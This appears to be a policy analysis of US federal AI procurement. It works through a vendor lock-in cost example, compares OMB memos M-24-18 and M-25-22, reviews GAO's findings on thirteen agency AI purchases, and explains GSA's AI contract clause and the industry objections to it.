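Suppose the fraud detector's contract is about to end. The incumbent asks $2.0 million to renew it, and a rival offers an equally good system for $1.6 million. The table compares the rival's full cost under two versions of the original contract.

| Cost of moving to the rival, in $ million | Without the terms | With the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's price | 1.60 | 1.60 |
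| Converting data | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rebuilding labelled data | 0.20 | 0 |
| Training staff | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Egress fees | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 2.20 | 1.70 |

Without the terms, the agency stays with its more expensive vendor, because staying costs $2.0 million and moving would cost $2.2 million in all. With portable data, rights to the labelled claims, delivery of both and no egress fees, moving costs $1.7 million, so the agency moves and saves $0.3 million. The terms cut switching costs by $0.5 million, but the agency saves less than that because it would otherwise have stayed and not paid those costs.

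Each term has much less effect on its own. Banning egress fees alone would lower the rival's total to $2.15 million, and the agency would still stay with its current vendor. Portable data alone would save $50,000.

Vendors may charge for these terms. Under the FAR, an agency that needs broader rights than usual in privately developed material should say so in the solicitation and compensate the vendor fairly. If the first vendor had added $0.2 million to its price for the terms, the agency would still have saved $0.1 million overall, but if the vendor had added $0.4 million, the agency would have lost $0.1 million.

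When the agency signs the first contract, it also doesn't know whether a cheaper rival will turn up. If it puts the chance at one in two, the expected saving is only $0.15 million. Broad rights are worth buying to save money only if they cost less than the expected saving, so even the $0.2 million charge is too high.

That calculation leaves out how the incumbent might respond. Without the terms, it could raise its price to nearly $2.2 million before the agency had a financial reason to leave. With them, it would have to charge less than $1.7 million to keep the work, so the agency might save money without switching. Some rights are also worth paying for even when they save no money, and the officials who could not share their damage assessments would probably have valued the right to do so.

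Taking the copyright would not increase the saving here, because delivery and unlimited rights already give the rival the labelled claims in a usable form and permission to work with them. The agency would need another reason to pay for copyright assignment, such as keeping the detector's workings from people who want to cheat it.

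## What the April 2025 replacement changed and how agencies buy AI now

In January 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-18 and M-24-10. OMB released the replacements on 3 April. In the White House announcement, Lynne Parker of the Office of Science and Technology Policy said the new memos would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and support a competitive American market. Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated procurement. Neither official named a provision of M-24-18 that had delayed a purchase.

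M-25-22 kept much of the old memo. It has the same exemption for common commercial products, with the same example of a word processor, and the same exclusions for incidental AI and national security systems. The main change to how purchases are sorted came from M-25-21, the companion memo on using AI, which merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact AI".

### What OMB kept, cut and added

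| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Data for independent tests | Chosen by the agency and kept from the vendor as far as practicable | Defined by the agency; the vendor should not have access |
| Monitoring | Regular, for instance quarterly | Regular, for instance quarterly or twice a year |
| Lock-in | Six principles, "where relevant and practicable" | Terms required where applicable, such as portability, knowledge transfer and clear prices |
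| Data rights | Terms dividing ownership and rights | The same, under an agency-wide process |
| Disclosing test results | Contracts could not forbid it | Contracts cannot forbid *internal* disclosure |
| Training commercial AI | Recommended permanent bar covering agency data and outputs | Permanent bar covering non-public inputs and the results, unless the agency consents |
| New AI features | Vendor gives notice | Agency considers requiring notice |
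| Serious incidents | Report generally within 72 hours, for AI affecting rights or safety | No such term |
| Bias test results | Required "where appropriate", for the same systems | No such term |
| Generative AI and biometrics | Separate terms | Left to later OMB "playbooks" |
| Existing contracts | Amend those for AI affecting rights or safety | Covered only on renewal or extension |
| American AI | No preference | Policy of maximising its use |
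| Ending use | No criteria | Agency sets criteria where practicable |

OMB also dropped the old memo's section on environmental impact. (Buyers who cite M-25-22 should use its headings. The list of agency-level requirements starts at letter b, so the memo's own cross-references to it are one letter off.)

Under OMB's new terms, the agency with the hypothetical fraud detector could still have tested the system on its own claims and found that it wrongly flagged one group more often than the other. But the contract could have barred the agency from sharing those results outside the government. OMB would not have specifically instructed the agency to demand bias test results from the vendor, and the vendor might have had no deadline for reporting that the system had started cutting people off from benefits by mistake.

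Other requirements can restore some of the lost protection. Contracts for high-impact AI must ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum risk practices, and vendors should supply enough information for the agency to complete an impact assessment. Agencies must also consider and mitigate risks to civil rights "as appropriate" throughout a purchase. But contracting officers could copy the old memo's list of eight categories of vendor information, and under the new memo they must work out what "reasonable" documentation means for each system.

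The ban on training now covers less data but is firmer in one respect. OMB advises agencies to include it in their data-rights procedures, and contract terms must be consistent with those procedures, so an agency that follows the advice makes the ban a requirement for its own contracts.

The preference for American AI applies to products "developed and produced in the United States". OMB did not explain how to classify a product that an American company builds on a foreign model, a serious omission because many vendors build on models they did not make. The new criteria for ending use are more practical. For example, an agency might decide in advance to reconsider a system if its price rises, its performance falls or the vendor proposes new conditions.

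OMB gave GSA 100 days to plan public guides to buying AI and 200 days to build an online repository where agencies could share contract language and negotiated prices. In M-24-18, OMB had left it to the Chief AI Officers Council to consider sharing sample clauses.

### A gap of 180 days

M-24-18's terms for ordinary AI took effect for solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, but OMB rescinded the memo on 3 April. Its replacement, M-25-22, applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days later, starting on 30 September. If an agency published a solicitation on 1 June, neither memo's general terms required it to seek portable data or access for testing, although the FAR and other policies still applied. M-25-22 covers the resulting contract only if the agency exercises an option to renew or extend it after 30 September.

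The gap covered nearly all of the second half of the federal fiscal year, which also ends on 30 September. Agencies had until 29 December to update their internal procedures, so the first solicitations under the new memo could go out three months before those updates were due.

A note in GAO's April 2026 report says instead that Executive Order 14148 rescinded M-24-18 in January 2025, which would mean the general terms never took effect. M-25-22 is the better authority because it states that it "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memo, and OMB would hardly have needed to rescind a memo that had already been rescinded.

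### Thirteen purchases

The same GAO report is the most detailed account of how agencies had been buying AI. GAO selected four acquisitions each from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, three from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two from GSA. These included systems for face matching at airports, analysis of veterans' benefit claims and targeting for an Army combat vehicle. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, along with programme documents, and interviewed the officials involved, as well as officials at the Department of Commerce.

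GAO grouped the difficulties into six areas: finding technical experts, securing data rights, slow procedures, defining requirements, testing, and price. Slow procedures push buyers towards existing contracts, which may lack suitable terms. VA leaders said a contract under the FAR can take two years to award. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help write disaster plans for local communities. They could not meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they used an existing one, and then found that they could not require the vendor to test the system after award.

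The Defense Department also rushed Maven. To get the technology quickly, it first funded the programme without well-defined requirements, so officials had no contractual basis for holding vendors to weekly deliverables. They have since started adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

Prices could also be high. One proposal for the Army vehicle included licence fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army rejected it.

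GAO's main complaint was that agencies were not writing down what they learned. VA dropped a system for spotting signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because it added too little to justify its cost, but recorded no lessons, though it had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. FEMA officials noticed that their damage-assessment model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another twelve months. (Homeland Security reported in February 2026 that FEMA had since retired both the damage model and the planning tool.)

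None of the four agencies required staff to collect such lessons, so they had little to put in the repository that OMB wanted. GAO recommended that each agency change its policies to require staff to collect the lessons systematically and submit them to the repository. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

Thirteen purchases cannot show how common these problems are. GAO chose them for variety, partly from public inventories and news reports, and called the sample nongeneralizable. GAO also started from problems that most of the five agencies had named and then checked the others, so its finding that all five faced all six difficulties is less striking than it sounds. The cases can still show how a problem arises. For example, FEMA gave up testing to save time on the contract for its planning tool.

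The finding about lessons learned is better supported, because GAO read the agencies' written policies as well as interviewing their staff. But it covers policies in effect in September 2025, before OMB's December deadline for updating them. Every contract in the sample also predates M-25-22, so the study could not test whether the new memo's terms work.

### One seller's terms for many agencies

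In July 2025 OMB directed agencies to consolidate purchases of common goods and services through GSA. GSA had already launched OneGov, a programme for negotiating technology deals on behalf of the whole government, and in August 2025 it announced agreements with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That summer the Defense Department instead signed its own agreements with four AI companies, worth up to $200 million each, under an authority that is generally outside the FAR. GAO noted that such agreements can attract companies that avoid ordinary federal contracts, but that they risk reducing accountability and transparency.

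In October 2026, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported that agencies would get a 40% discount on usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase. The lack of a minimum fits M-25-22, which lists minimum spending requirements among the practices that can concentrate an agency's business with one vendor. The discount could still deepen an agency's dependence on one company.

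Central buying also lets GSA's contract language reach many agencies at once. VA officials had told GAO that government-wide standard language would help them hold vendors responsible for information security. GSA's clause 552.239-7001 provides some of that language.

### The clause and its critics

GSA published the first draft of the clause on 6 March 2026, after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called "the government's very public breakup with Anthropic". The dispute drew attention to the government's terms for buying AI, but the clause also stemmed from M-25-22's earlier instruction to include certain terms in AI contracts, according to Wiley's alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), directed contracting officers to put the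 clause in all solicitations and contracts for AI capabilities. It took its definition of "American AI Systems" from OMB but left unclear which systems qualify.

Vendors objected at once. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, warned that the clause could limit agencies' access to commercial AI and did not match OMB's guidance. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) lists the clause's broad scope and ban on foreign AI among the reasons for the criticism. GSA had planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in the next "refresh", a periodic update of their standard terms. It dropped that plan and extended the comment period by two weeks, to 3 April.

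The June revision covered only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA also exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, protected material that contractors already owned, and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before it could terminate a contract for cause. GSA invited comments until 3 August in its official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

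PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence that contractors would have to grant the government, but wanted a phased start. The larger dispute was over who is responsible for a model the contractor did not make. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that the requirements had to pass down the whole supply chain, including to companies with no part in the main contract.

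Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported objections to the clause from Nvidia and Palantir. Nvidia argued that someone who publishes an open model may never see government data and so could not carry out duties to protect it. Palantir, which runs platforms that use other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. Palantir also urged GSA to withdraw the rule and denied that GSA had the authority to make a government-wide rule.

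Both complaints about control have some merit, because a duty that nobody in the supply chain can perform protects nothing. But if neither the platform nor the model's publisher is responsible, the agency bears the risk, and it usually knows less about the model than either does.

### What the final clause requires

GSA settled most of this in the final clause, which passes requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The main contractor remains responsible for compliance and must use its "best efforts" to vet these subcontractors. It need not pass down requirements about foreign control for fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models with only their weights published.

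The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. It covers document and productivity tools, so a word processor with a prominent writing assistant could be exempt from M-25-22 and still fall under the clause. It does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI unless the contracting officer says otherwise. It also does not cover predictive systems without an LLM, so the agency with the fraud detector would probably have to write its own terms from M-25-22.

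**Government data.** The clause protects what GSA calls "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. For example, if an agency's staff suddenly ask dozens of questions about one company, the logs might reveal an investigation even though no single question does. Hosting and support companies may access government data only as far as the contract requires. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click.

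A contractor has 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause. It has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the model's outputs less accurate or its performance worse. Neither rule fully replaces M-24-18's incident reports. For example, neither deadline applies if a chatbot gives a veteran seriously harmful advice without a breach of the clause or a change to the model.

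The government may run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing, and may suspend use of the LLM at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem, so the final version is worse for vendors on this point.

**Termination.** If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor must pay the cost of decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the affected order's value. On a $2 million order, the contractor pays at most $500,000 and the agency pays the rest.

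### "Unbiased AI"

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, also affects vendors by requiring agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles". OMB issued guidance on it, M-26-04, that December. GSA's June draft banned contractors from embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" in their models, but the final clause mostly drops this language. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the LLM prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Contractors must still document on request how they meet the unbiased AI principles, though the clause no longer lists those principles.

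*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the changes. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thought the changes showed that the requirement had been technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the shorter version to do much less harm, but worried that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because contractors can't know what the phrase means. That seems the most serious problem left in this part of the clause. A vendor can measure whether its model's error rate differs between two groups, as the agency did with the fraud detector, but it has no comparable way to test for ideological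 content that the buyer hasn't defined.

### When the clause applies

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its acquisition regulation before formal rulemaking. In April, it had told its contracting staff to follow the text of such deviations instead of the codified rules (GSA, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, though officers could use it in new contracts before then and may choose to add it to existing ones.

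GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts on 6 November, as part of Refresh 34. An agency ordering from a schedule vendor should check that the clause is in that vendor's contract before relying on it. GSA also plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but had set no dates when it issued the deviation.
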